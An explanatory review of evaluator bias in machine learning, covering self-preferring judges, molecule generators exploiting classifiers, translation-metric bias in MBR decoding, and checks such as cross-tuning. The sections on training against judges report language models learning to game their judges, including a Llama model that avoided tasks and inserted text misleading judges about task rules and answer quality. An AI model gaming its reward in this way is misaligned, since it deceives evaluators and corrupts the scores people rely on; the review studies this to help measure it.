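Judges of image descriptions have a similar problem. In *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026) had twelve models that process both images and text describe 4,500 pictures and score their own and one another's descriptions, producing about 1.3 million scores. They put all judges on the same scale, then measured how far each judge's score for a model's descriptions was from the judges' average, in standard deviations between judges. All twelve models scored their own descriptions above that average, and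 InternVL2.5-8B had the largest gap, at 3.02 standard deviations. When judges mostly agree, even a small difference can produce a large value on this measure, and these figures don't show how many places a model would gain in a ranking.

Some related models also favoured each other, particularly in the LLaVA family. Koyama and colleagues suggest that shared components and training data cause this. A weighted combination of several judges reduced the bias while maintaining agreement with human ratings.

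The make-up of a panel affects its verdicts, as does its size. In Awuni and colleagues' study, a panel where one judge shared a family with one of the candidates gave a different outcome from a balanced panel in 18.5% of comparisons. Removing one family from the balanced panel changed between 2.2% and 13.4% of outcomes, depending on the family. These percentages refer to verdicts on individual pairs of answers, many of them close, so the overall ranking of the four families would change less often.

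## What happens when a generator is optimised against the model that scores it?

The evaluator's score rises faster than quality, and sometimes keeps rising while quality falls. A second evaluator usually reveals part of the gap between score and quality, but not the part caused by weaknesses it shares with the first.

When the evaluator's score is itself the objective, as it was for the generators trained on the Fréchet distance, optimisation can use anything that raises the score. Suppose it raises real quality by Q. It also exploits weaknesses that both evaluators have, which add W to both scores, and weaknesses that only the first evaluator has, which add P to that evaluator's score alone. Then

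gain under the first evaluator = Q + W + P

gain under the second evaluator = Q + W.

Suppose the real gain (Q) is 1, both evaluators overstate it by 2 (W), and the first overstates it by a further 3 (P). The first evaluator then shows a gain of 6 and the second a gain of 3. The difference between them gives P, but the two scores can't separate Q from W.

### Molecules scored by near-identical classifiers

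Drug designers use generators to propose molecules that should act on a chosen protein. Making and testing a molecule is slow, so they train a classifier on known active and inactive molecules, and the generator searches for new molecules with the highest predicted chance of being active. Renz, Van Rompaey and colleagues (2019), in *On Failure Modes of Molecule Generators and Optimizers*, tested whether such a search exploits the classifier:

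1. Divide a set of molecules into two random halves with the same share of active ones.
2. Train a classifier on the first half. Its score guides the search.
3. Train a second classifier, the model control, on the same half with a different random seed.
4. Train a third classifier, the data control, on the other half.
5. Run the search and record all three scores as it proceeds.

All three classifiers are random forests, and a molecule's score is the share of trees that predict it is active. The guiding classifier and the model control are trained on the same molecules, so a gap between their scores can only come from random choices in growing the trees. A gap between the guiding classifier and the data control can also come from chance patterns in the first half of the data. If several active molecules there have a chlorine atom in the same place, the guiding classifier may give higher scores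 to molecules with chlorine, and the data control may not.

The experiment ran each of three search methods ten times for each of three proteins. The guiding score kept rising, while both control scores ended up lower than it on average and sometimes fell. The gap was larger for the data control, according to *An Empirical Critique of Molecular Generation Evaluation*, a set of notes on the paper. Renz and colleagues concluded that the search was exploiting biases of the guiding classifier, and suggested ending the search once the control scores stop rising.

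### Did the classifiers disagree from the start?

Langevin, Vuilleumier and Bianciotto (2022), in *Explaining and avoiding failure modes in goal-directed generation of small molecules*, reproduced the gap but explained it differently. They asked whether, even without any search, ordinary molecules with high guiding scores would also get lower control scores.

The researchers set aside 10% of each dataset and enlarged it tenfold with close chemical variants. Among the molecules with the highest guiding scores, the scores from the guiding classifier and the data control differed by about 0.3 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. For EGFR, one of the three proteins, these molecules scored between 0.5 and 0.6 on the guiding classifier but below 0.2 on the data control.

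Noisy classifiers would produce this. The EGFR dataset has 842 molecules, but only 40 are active, so each classifier learned from about 20 active examples. Two forests trained on different sets of 20 will give high scores to different molecules. Some of the top molecules under one forest score well by chance, so they tend to score lower under the other.

Langevin and colleagues then checked whether this disagreement was large enough to explain the gap during the search. For each generated molecule, they drew control scores from set-aside molecules with a similar guiding score and worked out a range that should contain 95% of the control scores. The generated molecules' observed control scores never fell below this range.

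This test is lenient because the range appears to describe individual molecules, while the observed scores are averages over many. An average can fall well short of its expected value and still be inside the range. The comparison also lacks data at high scores. For EGFR, no set-aside molecule was comparable to any molecule that the search pushed above a guiding score of 0.6.

Their second experiment is more convincing. They built two tasks on which the classifiers agreed from the start. In one, they paired similar molecules and put one of each pair in each half. In the other, they kept the original data for the protein JAK2 but used 200 trees instead of 100 and required at least three molecules in each leaf. The three scores then stayed close together throughout the search. However, this time the search also started from the set-aside molecules instead of a random sample from a large public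 database, so the better classifiers may not fully explain the result. Langevin and colleagues say that the search could still be exploiting biases.

The original measurement still holds. Molecules scored much higher under the classifier that guided the search than under an equally good one. The cause is less certain, because picking the top molecules under one noisy classifier creates a gap even if the search doesn't exploit that classifier. For a comparison between generators, the size of the gap matters more than its cause. Under either explanation, a generator optimised against one of these random forests will look better under that forest than under the other.

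The second experiment also revealed a weakness that all three forests shared. Their scores agreed, but some of the molecules were useless to a chemist. One search method produced repeated nitrogen-rich rings and long chains with bonds between sulphur atoms. In the notation above, P was close to zero but W was not. The three forests had the same design and used the same 1,024-bit summary of each molecule's structure, so a shared weakness isn't surprising. *Evaluating AI-Generated Molecules for Drug Discovery*, a later review, still lists exploitation of the score as a risk for generators of this kind.

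### Choosing the translation with the best score

Most translation systems can produce many versions of a sentence. The simplest way to get just one is greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next word. Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding produces a set of candidates and uses a metric to choose between them:

1. Sample a number of candidate translations, for example 128.
2. Score each candidate with the metric, treating every other candidate in turn as if it were the correct translation.
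3. Output the candidate with the highest average score.

Suppose the metric compares three candidates and gives 0.9 for A against B, 0.5 for A against C, and 0.6 for B against C. The averages are 0.70 for A, 0.75 for B and 0.55 for C, so the system outputs B. Some metrics can score each candidate directly, without a reference translation.

The metrics come in two main families. Learned metrics, such as COMET, BLEURT and MetricX, are neural networks trained to predict human ratings. Lexical metrics, such as BLEU and chrF, count the words or strings of characters that a translation shares with a human reference.

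Researchers knew early on that this procedure could expose a metric's flaws. *Identifying Weaknesses in Machine Translation Metrics Through Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (2022) used it to look for flaws in COMET. *Epsilon Sampling Rocks* (2023) warned of "metric honey pots", translations that score well without being especially good. The usual precaution was to select translations with one metric and evaluate them with another.

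*Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag, 2024) tested that precaution with 128 candidates per sentence from Gemini 1.0 Pro. The table shows average scores over 14 language pairs for some of the paper's metrics. Lower is better for MetricX, and higher is better for the rest.

| Translations selected with | MetricX | XCOMET-XXL | COMET22 | BLEURT | chrF |
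|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No metric (greedy) | 1.58 | 82.3 | 85.2 | 77.3 | 57.2 |
| MetricX | 0.66 | 85.5 | 84.9 | 76.6 | 50.3 |
| XCOMET-XXL | 1.25 | 89.9 | 85.0 | 76.6 | 50.4 |
| COMET22 | 1.40 | 84.7 | 87.4 | 78.1 | 55.3 |
| BLEURT | 1.35 | 83.8 | 85.5 | 82.3 | 53.2 |
| chrF | 1.54 | 82.6 | 85.7 | 77.8 | 58.6 |

Each metric gives its best score to the translations selected with it. MetricX and chrF rank the six rows in almost opposite orders. Only one of the 15 pairs of rows has the same order under both metrics, with chrF selection above greedy decoding, so Kendall's tau is (1 − 14)/15, or about −0.87.

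The scores alone don't show which metric is right. chrF penalises good translations that use different words from the reference, so its scores for the translations selected using the learned metrics could be unfairly low.

### What human raters found

Kovacs and colleagues had people mark the errors in translations of 400 passages for each of six language pairs. Selecting translations with a single metric generally failed to beat greedy decoding. It was significantly worse in four cases, including selection with MetricX for Chinese to English.

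Checking a result with a second metric may help little. When translations were selected with MetricX-QE, a version of MetricX that needs no reference, people rated them worse than greedy translations, but six other learned metrics, including MetricX and XCOMET-XXL, scored them better. COMET22, BLEURT and chrF scored them worse, as people did, so a researcher's conclusion would have depended on which second metric they used.

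In one example, a seller says in Chinese that an order hasn't been shipped yet. MetricX and XCOMET-XXL both selected a fluent English version that says the item is out of stock. Both metrics scored this version better than the correct greedy translation, while COMET22 scored it worse. Kovacs and colleagues suggest that MetricX is vulnerable because it compares candidates only with each other, not with the original sentence, so candidates that share a fluent mistake improve one another's scores.

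Older studies found that people did prefer translations selected with a single metric. Kovacs and colleagues think that selection used to help mainly by making translations more fluent, and that because language models are now fluent without it, it only makes translations less accurate. This fits most of their ratings, but the effect varied between kinds of text. For Chinese manuals, translations selected with MetricX had an average error score of 2.60, against 1.70 for greedy decoding. For English speech transcripts translated into German, translations selected with MetricX-QE had fewer errors than greedy ones (2.60 against 3.59), though that difference isn't statistically significant. Only one person rated each translation, so the smaller differences deserve caution.

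Selecting with several metrics worked better. When Kovacs and colleagues chose the candidate with the best average rank across a mix of learned and lexical metrics, people rated the results significantly better than greedy translations. This method selects a bad translation only if several metrics overrate it.

### A different metric may be no better

In *Adding Chocolate to MINT*, Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025) call the problem "metric interference", which means using the same metric, or a related one, both to improve a system and to evaluate it. They studied two forms of it.

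The milder form of optimisation is to select training data with a metric. They trained a small language model, Gemma 2B, on 80,000 translation examples from a pool of 10 million, chosen either at random or for having the best scores from one metric. The results below are for English to Chinese, and lower is again better for MetricX.

| Training examples selected with | CometKiwi | XCOMET-QE | MetricX-QE |
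|---|---|---|---|
| No metric (random) | 67.8 | 69.5 | 3.93 |
| CometKiwi | 73.0 | 73.2 | 2.59 |
| XCOMET-QE | 68.5 | 74.8 | 3.30 |
| MetricX-QE | 72.1 | 73.8 | 2.44 |

Selection beat random sampling on all three metrics, so most of the gain is probably real. But each metric ranks the model trained on its own selection highest, so these scores can't show which selection method is best.

MBR decoding is the stronger form of this optimisation. For English to Chinese, selecting among 20 candidates with COMET raised the COMET score from 87.22 to 88.38. A gain of that size would normally mean that people prefer the new translations more than 90% of the time. Yet BLEURT fell slightly, from 72.89 to 72.55, and chrF fell from 43.23 to 39.75. In the other three language directions that Pombal and colleagues tested, selecting with either COMET or BLEURT also raised the other metric's score, perhaps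 because the two were trained on similar data. Checking the improvement with the other metric would therefore have confirmed it.

A larger test comes from WMT, an annual machine translation conference where people rate competing systems. In 2024, its organisers published an automatic ranking while the human ratings were still under way. The ranking, *Preliminary WMT24 Ranking of General MT Systems and LLMs* (2024), combined two metrics with different architectures and pretrained networks, MetricX and CometKiwi, to limit bias. One competitor, Tower-V2, had selected its translations with COMET, which was not one of these two metrics but is closely related to CometKiwi. Tower-V2 came first in all 11 language pairs in the automatic ranking, but human raters did not rank it first in all of them.

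Pombal and colleagues measured how well metrics reproduced the human comparisons between Tower-V2 and its rivals, on a scale where 1 is perfect. COMET scored 0.828, even though it had guided the selection. MetricX scored 0.822 and XCOMET 0.820, so switching to either would not have made the comparison more accurate. chrF, which has little in common with COMET, scored only 0.596, so an evaluator can be independent of the optimisation and still be too crude to judge good systems.

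They also tried correcting COMET's scores. They trained a random forest on translations that no metric had selected, to predict COMET's score from several other metrics, and then used the prediction in place of Tower-V2's real COMET score. This barely changed accuracy over all systems (0.828 again), but raised it from 0.678 to 0.685 in comparisons with the strongest rivals. The correction still depends on the other metrics, which may share some of COMET's bias.

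The WMT organisers treat the automatic scores as provisional. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) warns that its results may favour systems that use a metric to choose among candidate translations, and that human ratings will replace them. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, 2025) reports that professional annotators then rated the systems. WMT (2026) again relies on human evaluation.

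### Training a language model against a judge

Developers often train language models with reinforcement learning. The model generates answers, a judge scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The judge may be a reward model, a network trained to predict which answers people prefer.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a "gold" reward model to supply preferences in place of humans. They trained a second reward model to imitate it, then optimised language models against the second model. The gold score rose at first but fell with further optimisation, while the second model's score kept rising. Larger reward models were less prone to this overoptimisation.

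In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) adapted the design to judges that reason in writing before giving a score. Their reference judge, gpt-oss-120b, scored answers from 0 to 9. They used about 164,000 of these scores to train smaller judges based on Qwen3, then trained three language models with 4 to 8 billion parameters against each judge. The reference judge then scored the trained models' answers to 1,000 new prompts.

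Nearly all the models eventually got close to the maximum score from the judge used in training. The reference judge's scores depended on the type of training judge:

| Training judge | Agreement with the reference judge | Trained models' final scores from the reference judge |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Poor |
| Qwen3-14B, no reasoning, given rubrics | 89.7 | Poor |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning without the reference judge's examples | 86.0 | Poor |
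| Qwen3-4B, reasoning learned from the reference judge | 85.9 | High |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning learned from the reference judge | 89.3 | High |

The agreement figures, where 100 would be perfect, come from a fixed set of answers and poorly predict what happens in training. The judge with the highest agreement led to poor results, while one of the judges with the lowest agreement led to high scores. A fixed set contains few of the strange answers that a model produces after hundreds of training steps.

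Reading the answers undermines the reasoning judges' apparent success. Liu and colleagues inspected about 100 answers from a Llama 3.1 8B model trained against the 4B reasoning judge. The model consistently avoided the task and added text that misled the judge about what the task allowed and how good the answer was. This text also misled the reference judge. Warning against the trick in the judge's instructions didn't help.

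The trick also worked on Arena-Hard, where the prompts were different and GPT-4.1 compared answers in pairs. The same Llama model scored 89.6% on creative writing, just above DeepSeek-R1 (89.2%), but only 39.1% on the benchmark's hard prompts. Another Llama model, trained against an 8B judge that compares pairs, learned a similar way of misleading the judge. It scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on hard prompts, close to OpenAI's o3 (92.4% and 86.8%).

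So three evaluators gave high scores to bad answers, and their agreement wasn't evidence of quality. But they weren't fully independent, because the training judge had learned its reasoning from the reference judge, and the reference judge and GPT-4.1 both come from OpenAI. Liu and colleagues chose GPT-4.1 over Gemini 2.5, the benchmark's other default judge, because GPT-4.1's versions are easier to track. A judge from another company might have rejected these answers. The Llama model's two Qwen counterparts did less well on Arena-Hard, so training doesn't always produce an exploit that carries over this strongly.

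The table suggests that the smaller judges may have learned the reference judge's weaknesses as well as its strengths by imitating its reasoning, so whatever fooled them fooled the reference judge too. It's also possible that reasoning judges resist the easy exploits, and the generator keeps training until it finds one that works on stronger judges. The experiments don't distinguish between these explanations.

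### Training against a judge when the answer is known

Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, replaced the reference judge with the answer key to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Wang trained models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters against eight fixed judges, in 12 pairings. Each judge saw a problem and a proposed solution, but not the correct answer, and decided whether the solution was right. The table shows the smaller model with six of the judges, before and after 150 training steps. The smaller model's accuracy before training was 33%.

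| Judge | Accuracy after training | Answers the judge accepts, before → after | Wrong answers the judge accepts, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 9% | 68% → 100% | 45% → 99% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 25% | 57% → 91% | 27% → 86% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 33% | 47% → 58% | 16% → 47% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 11% | 60% → 91% | 45% → 91% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 30% | 60% → 88% | 28% → 76% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 21% | 59% → 94% | 27% → 89% |

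Every judge accepted more answers after training, but accuracy never improved. If six developers each reported the acceptance rate from their own judge, 13 of the 15 pairs of models would be ranked in the wrong order, and the model that solves 9% of the problems would have a perfect score.

None of the 12 pairings raised average accuracy by more than 4 percentage points at any stage of training. To test whether the training method was at fault, Wang repeated it with the answer key as the reward. The larger model's accuracy then rose by 5.4 points, so the judges had limited that model's improvement. The smaller model gained 2.2 points, which could be chance, so its earlier failure to improve can't be attributed to the judges. However, its accuracy fell sharply under the weaker judges, which shows that their rewards could do harm.

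Wang mainly asked what determines how quickly and how deeply a model exploits its judge. One theory is that this depends on the gap in ability between judge and model, so a judge far stronger than the model should take longer to exploit. The other is that the judge's own ability matters most.

Two pairings can be compared directly. By Wang's measure, the gap was 2.40 for the 0.5B model with the 3B Qwen judge and 1.49 for the 1.5B model with the 7B Qwen judge. Wang rescaled the judge's rate of accepting wrong answers so that 0 is its initial rate and 1 means it accepts all of them. The pairing with the larger gap reached 0.5 after about 26 steps, and the one with the smaller gap after about 90. In a second planned comparison, the pairing with the larger gap again reached 0.5 sooner (19 steps against 37). Both results contradict the gap theory.

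Judges that were better at telling right answers from wrong ones before training were also exploited less by the end of it, with a rank correlation of −0.69 between ability and the final level on the 0-to-1 scale. The larger judge in each family was exploited less, but size was only a rough guide. Among judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the final level was 0.37 for Qwen, 0.67 for Llama and 0.85 for OLMo. With 12 pairings, Wang couldn't formally separate the two theories. Only one judge was smaller than the model it scored, and it solved the problems about as well as that model did, so the results provide little evidence about models that are far more capable than their judges.

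Wang also tested whether Llama 3.2 3B would catch the wrong answers that had fooled the Qwen judges. On the same scale, answers that had fooled the 1.5B Qwen judge scored 0.05 and −0.18, so Llama accepted them about as often as ordinary wrong answers, or less often. Answers that had fooled the 3B and 7B judges scored between 0.07 and 0.36, although the 7B figures include some correct answers that Wang's software had misread as wrong. Zhou (2026), whom Wang cites, also found that errors carried over between judge families.

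These numbers are small and noisy, but they fit the results from Liu and colleagues. A second judge may easily catch errors that a weak judge misses, but it is more likely to miss those that a strong judge misses. Adding a second judge would then help least when the first is strong.

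## Which checks detect evaluator-specific bias?

The most direct check is cross-tuning, which means tuning each generator with two evaluator families and scoring both versions with each family. It shows how much of a score depends on using the same family for tuning and scoring, but it requires twice as many tuning runs. Less demanding checks can show that a ranking depends on the evaluator, though usually not why. None of these checks can detect a weakness that all the evaluators share, so finding one requires measurements by people or in a laboratory.

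### Cross-tuning

Suppose the two families are gradient-boosted trees, represented by CatBoost, and neural networks, represented by a multilayer perceptron. Tune the generator once with each, using the same validation rows and the same number of trials. Then retrain both winning versions with several random seeds and score each with CatBoost and with the perceptron on the real test rows. In the invented figures below, Generator A's four scores combine into a contrast. The first name in each bracket is the tuning evaluator and the second is the scoring evaluator:

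S(CatBoost, CatBoost) − S(perceptron, CatBoost) − S(CatBoost, perceptron) + S(perceptron, perceptron)

= 0.80 − 0.77 − 0.74 + 0.78 = 0.07.

If CatBoost simply found better settings, both scores of the CatBoost-tuned version would rise equally and the contrast wouldn't change. A lenient evaluator wouldn't change it either, because it would raise the scores of both versions equally. The contrast therefore measures only the match with CatBoost gained by tuning with CatBoost, plus the match with the perceptron gained by tuning with the perceptron.

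Kotelnikov and colleagues' check omits S(perceptron, CatBoost), which can be needed to detect a match between a tuned model and its evaluator. In the earlier example of a noisy perceptron, the CatBoost-tuned version won even under the perceptron, which hid its match with CatBoost. Cross-tuning would have revealed the match, because the full contrast is 2.45 − 1.20 − 1.96 + 1.50 = 0.79.

A positive contrast for one generator doesn't make a comparison unfair, because its rivals may have gained just as much. Generator B, also invented, gained much less:

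| Tuned with | Scored by | Generator A | Generator B | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CatBoost | CatBoost | 0.80 | 0.79 | A |
| Perceptron | CatBoost | 0.77 | 0.78 | B |
| CatBoost | Perceptron | 0.74 | 0.76 | B |
| Perceptron | Perceptron | 0.78 | 0.76 | A |
| Contrast | | 0.07 | 0.01 | |

A beats B whenever the same family does the tuning and the scoring, but loses whenever the families differ. The difference of 0.06 between their contrasts measures A's advantage from using the same family. A paper that used CatBoost for both steps, or the perceptron for both, would have ranked A first.

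Equal contrasts usually mean that tuning treated two generators alike. But the contrasts can also be equal when one generator gains all its match with CatBoost and the other gains all its match with the perceptron. A comparison using only CatBoost would then favour the first generator. A third evaluator from an unrelated family can separate the CatBoost gain from the perceptron gain. Suppose both versions of A score 0.72 with logistic regression, which suggests that they are equally good in general. A's gain in match is then 0.80 − 0.77 = 0.03 for CatBoost and 0.78 − 0.74 = 0.04 for the perceptron.

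The contrast is noisier than a single score. If each score has an independent standard error of 0.005, the contrast's standard error is 0.010, and the difference between two generators' contrasts has a standard error of about 0.014. The result of the tuning search also depends partly on chance. Even two settings chosen at random would usually differ somewhat in how well they match CatBoost, so one pair of searches on one dataset is weak evidence. Repeating the comparison on several datasets averages out this chance variation.

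Cross-tuning also misses a generator's match with an evaluator if that match is present at every setting. For example, a generator built from XGBoost models may always suit boosted-tree evaluators. Both tuned versions would then have the same advantage, which would cancel when they are compared.

### Scoring with a family kept out of tuning

Using a held-out evaluator takes much less compute, because the generators are already trained. Researchers can choose a strong predictor from a family that was not used in tuning, preferably before seeing any scores. They can then train it on the finished synthetic tables and on the real training rows, and compare its ranking of the generators with the tuning evaluator's.

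If the leading generator changes under the held-out evaluator, tuning may have matched a generator to its original evaluator, or the generator may have suited that evaluator all along. The change doesn't show which explanation is right. If the held-out evaluator does far worse than CatBoost even when trained on real data, a third possibility is that it can't use relations that one generator preserved and another lost.

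Testing generators on a different task doesn't rule out evaluator-specific bias if the new evaluator is closely related to the old one. In *Under the Hood of Tabular Data Generation Models*, Kindji et al. (2024) tuned generators to make it hard for XGBoost to distinguish synthetic rows from real ones, then used CatBoost to measure how useful the synthetic data was for prediction. Tuning raised the median usefulness score of all four neural generators, with CTGAN's rising from 0.47 to 0.69. But XGBoost and CatBoost are both gradient-boosted trees, so part of the gain could come from tuning the generators to suit that family of models.

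Developers can avoid the problem by tuning a generator on its own validation loss. *TabFORGE* (2026), which introduces a pretrained model for generating tables, did this for most of the generators it compared. The exceptions were pretrained predictors adapted to generate rows. These had no suitable loss, so *TabFORGE* tuned them for global utility, the score that treats every column as a target in turn. A comparison by global utility would therefore favour the adapted predictors.

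### Dropping evaluators from the average

When a comparison averages several evaluators, recomputing the ranking with each one left out shows whether one evaluator determines the result. This check needs no new training.

Dropping one predictor at a time can also make a ranking look more robust than it is. Han and colleagues scored seven generators with XGBoost, CatBoost, random forest and a perceptron. Averaging the four published scores gives the order DiffICL, TabSYN, TabDDPM, TVAE, TabDiff, CTGAN, CTABGAN+, and dropping any one predictor leaves that order unchanged. But three of the four predictors are tree-based, so at least two of those always remain. Dropping all three moves TabSYN from second to fourth and swaps the two GANs at the bottom, which lowers Kendall's tau with the full ranking to 0.71. Dropping whole families of predictors is therefore a better check, although here it leaves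 only the perceptron, whose score for TabSYN was noisy.

Removing one judge at a time can also show how much an estimate of bias depends on each judge. Awuni and colleagues found that four language-model judges gave candidates from their own families 6.7 percentage points more support than candidates from other families. Removing the Qwen judge lowered the figure to 3.7 points, while removing any other judge raised it to between 7.1 and 9.1. The preference doesn't depend entirely on one judge, but its estimated size depends heavily on Qwen.

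### Is the disagreement larger than the noise?

Two evaluators may disagree only because the generators are too close to rank reliably. To test this:

1. Train each generator with at least five random seeds and draw one synthetic table from each.
2. Rank the generators separately for every combination of seed and evaluator.
3. Average Kendall's tau over pairs of rankings that have the same evaluator but different seeds.
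4. Average it over pairs that differ in both.

If both averages are about 0.75, changing the evaluator disturbs the ranking no more than retraining does. If they are 0.75 and 0.40, the evaluator matters. Pairs with the same seed but different evaluators would make the evaluators look more similar than they are, because both would be scoring the same tables, including their accidental quirks.

Kendall's coefficient of concordance does the same job for more than two rankings at once. For m rankings of n generators,

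W = 12D / (m²(n³ − n)),

where D is found by adding up each generator's ranks, subtracting the average total and summing the squares. If three evaluators rank three generators ABC, ACB and ABC, the totals are 3, 7 and 8, D is 14, and W is 168/216, or about 0.78. Random rankings give an average W of 1/m, so three evaluators should be compared with three seeds, not ten.

Poor generators inflate both measures because every evaluator ranks them last. Jiang and colleagues therefore recalculated their rank correlations using only the five best generators.

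A bootstrap measures how much the ranking depends on which rows are in the test set. It draws a new test set of the same size from the old one, with replacement, recomputes every score, and repeats this 1,000 times. If A beats B in 970 of the draws, A's lead is unlikely to be due to the choice of test rows. This takes little compute if the predictions are stored, but it doesn't measure chance variation in training, which requires training with several seeds. Related observations must also be resampled together. Awuni and colleagues resampled whole prompts, because several of their verdicts concerned the same prompt, and got a range of 5.3 to 8.4 points for the judges' average family preference.

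Seed noise is often large enough to decide the winner. Shrivastava (2026), in *Below what training size do deep tabular generators stop beating trivial baselines?*, compared seven generators on 12 datasets, using several training sizes from 200 to 20,000 rows for eight of the datasets. In 43 of the 53 combinations of dataset and size, the gap between the top two generators was smaller than the standard deviation across seeds. With five seeds, a gap of one standard deviation is about 1.6 standard errors of the difference between two averages, so few of these winners are secure. Some of these close results are harmless, because the top two were often nearly identical versions of SMOTE.

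The study doesn't show whether generator rankings vary more across evaluators than across seeds, because its main score, which it also used for tuning, averages results from logistic regression, random forest and XGBoost. Rankings on four naturally small medical datasets had an average tau of only 0.57 to 0.64 with rankings on large datasets cut down to a similar size. Changing the dataset can therefore reorder generators about as much as some changes of evaluator do.

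Swapping the order of two answers is a simple way to test whether a language-model judge's inconsistency is just noise. If a judge picks a given answer with probability p, independently each time and regardless of order, its two verdicts will conflict with probability 2p(1 − p), which is at most 0.5. Awuni and colleagues' Gemma judge reversed itself in 78.8% of pairs, so random error can't fully explain its reversals. If the judge ignored the content and picked the first answer with probability q, the conflict rate would be q² + (1 − q)², and 78.8% would imply a q of about 0.88.

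### Reference points

Scores are easier to interpret beside scores for data of known origin, such as real rows. If a synthetic table beats fresh real rows under one evaluator, that evaluator is probably rewarding smoothing or something else besides faithfulness. Shrivastava included a separate sample of real rows for this reason, as well as a generator that draws every column independently. Independent columns contain no relation between the features and the label, so their AUC should be about 0.5. On Adult with 200 training rows, the independent columns scored 0.488 ± 0.126 and the real rows scored 0.855 ± 0.013. The ± 0.126 shows how much AUC can vary by chance in a table this small.

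When synthetic rows are added to real ones, the natural baseline is the real rows alone. In one of Ma and colleagues' settings, random forest had an AUC of 0.902 without synthetic rows, and adding rows from five of the seven generators lowered it. Without this baseline, a generator could seem to help just because it scored slightly higher than the others.

Scoring a copy of the training rows mainly tests the measures, not the generators. Kindji and colleagues included one, called "Train Copy". XGBoost couldn't distinguish it from real test data, and its median usefulness score was 0.73, the same as any exact copy of the real table would get. A generator that only copied its training rows would therefore have scored well on both realism and TSTR. Only a measure of closeness to the training rows detected the copying.

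SMOTE is a less extreme reference. In the same benchmark, it matched the copy's median usefulness of 0.73, and in the median case 97% of its rows were closer to the training set than to the test set. Shrivastava paired large datasets with neural generators and found that in 23 of 24 pairings, the neural generator did not beat the best simple baseline by more than the variation between random seeds. SMOTE took about 0.1 seconds to fit, and TabDDPM took about 104. But an attacker trying to tell which real rows were in the training data had an AUC of 0.740 against SMOTE and 0.567 against TabDDPM. A generator that scores slightly below SMOTE on usefulness may therefore still be better for medical records.

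Chandrasegaran and colleagues calculated distances between sets of real photographs. Under DINOv2, the Fréchet distance to a million test images was 7.44 for 50,000 of those same images and 1.19 for the 100 million training images. Since all the images are real, the first distance is larger mostly because covariance is harder to estimate from a smaller sample. The fair reference for a generator scored on 50,000 images is therefore 7.44. Their baseline generator scored 76.25, about ten times that distance.

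### GUIDE

GUIDE, the evaluation procedure that Simionescu and Costa propose, combines several of these ideas. It divides the real data into a training set for the generator, an extra real set and a test set. It then trains the same type of classifier on four different collections and calculates an F1 score on the real test set for each:

- a_r, from the training set alone
- a_g, from generated data alone
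- a_rr, from the training set plus the extra real data
- a_rg, from the training set plus the same amount of generated data.

A separate classifier tries to distinguish real from generated examples, with a balanced accuracy of a_d. Three of GUIDE's four measures come from these five numbers:

Quality = a_g / a_r

Utility = (a_rg − a_r) / (a_rr − a_r)

Indistinguishability = 1 − 2|a_d − 0.5|.

Simionescu and Costa limit Quality and Utility to the range from 0 to 1. Suppose a model's F1 score is 0.80 when trained on real data, 0.76 on generated data, 0.84 on real data plus more real data, and 0.81 on real data plus generated data. Quality is 0.76/0.80 = 0.95, so training on generated data works nearly as well as training on real data. Utility is 0.01/0.04 = 0.25, so adding generated data improves F1 by a quarter as much as adding more real data. If a_d is 0.60, Indistinguishability is 0.80.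 GUIDE leaves Utility undefined when extra real data improves F1 by 0.001 or less, because the ratio would be mostly noise.

The fourth measure, Similarity, looks at each example's nearest neighbours within its class. If a share p of them are generated, the example scores

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

The value is 1 when half the neighbours are real and half are generated, 0 when all are of one kind, and about 0.72 when one in five is generated. GUIDE averages these values within each class, then takes the geometric mean across classes so that one badly reproduced class lowers the whole score.

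#### Deliberately damaged data

To test the measures, Simionescu and Costa started with "generated" data that came from the same distribution as the real data. They wrote down what they expected to happen, then damaged the data in five ways at increasing levels of severity: replacing examples with exact copies of training examples, replacing them with slightly noisy copies, replacing much of each class with one repeated example, flipping labels, and adding random noise to the features.

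As the share of copies rose, Utility fell at almost every step. The rank correlation between the share of copies and the decline in Utility was 1.00 for exact copies and 0.99 for noisy ones. Similarity rose just as consistently, and several standard distance and coverage measures also improved, so a comparison based only on resemblance would have ranked the data with more copies higher. Flipping labels lowered Quality and Utility but left every measure that doesn't use labels unchanged.

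These correlations describe the direction of change, not its size, and some results were unstable. Indistinguishability fell as copying increased in the main test but rose in a wider set of tests. Utility, the measure best at exposing copies, appears to depend heavily on the choice of classifier. Its correlation with the severity of exact copying was only 0.43 when the wider tests varied the classifier across nine types, compared with 0.99 when they varied the scoring rule instead.

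#### Ranking under uncertainty

GUIDE repeats its evaluation on many random subsets and ranks generators in two stages. It first subtracts a margin for uncertainty from each of the four scores and checks whether the result still reaches a threshold. Generators that fail fewer of these checks rank higher. Among generators that fail the same number, a simulation repeatedly draws a plausible value for every score and counts how often one generator is at least as good as another on all four measures and better on at least one.

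The simulation assumes each score is normally distributed and estimates the mean and standard deviation from its quartiles. If the quartiles are 0.70, 0.74 and 0.78, the mean is their average, 0.74, and the standard deviation is the interquartile range divided by 1.349, or about 0.06. The simulation draws the four values independently, although scores from the same subset probably vary together. It also doesn't include retraining the generator. Simionescu and Costa acknowledge that their margins aren't formal confidence bounds for F1, so the screens are best treated as warnings.

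All 13 molecular generators passed the Indistinguishability screen, but only three passed all four screens. On CIFAR-10, StyleGAN2-lite had the third-best FID but a Utility of 0, while the generator with the highest Utility ranked fourth on FID.

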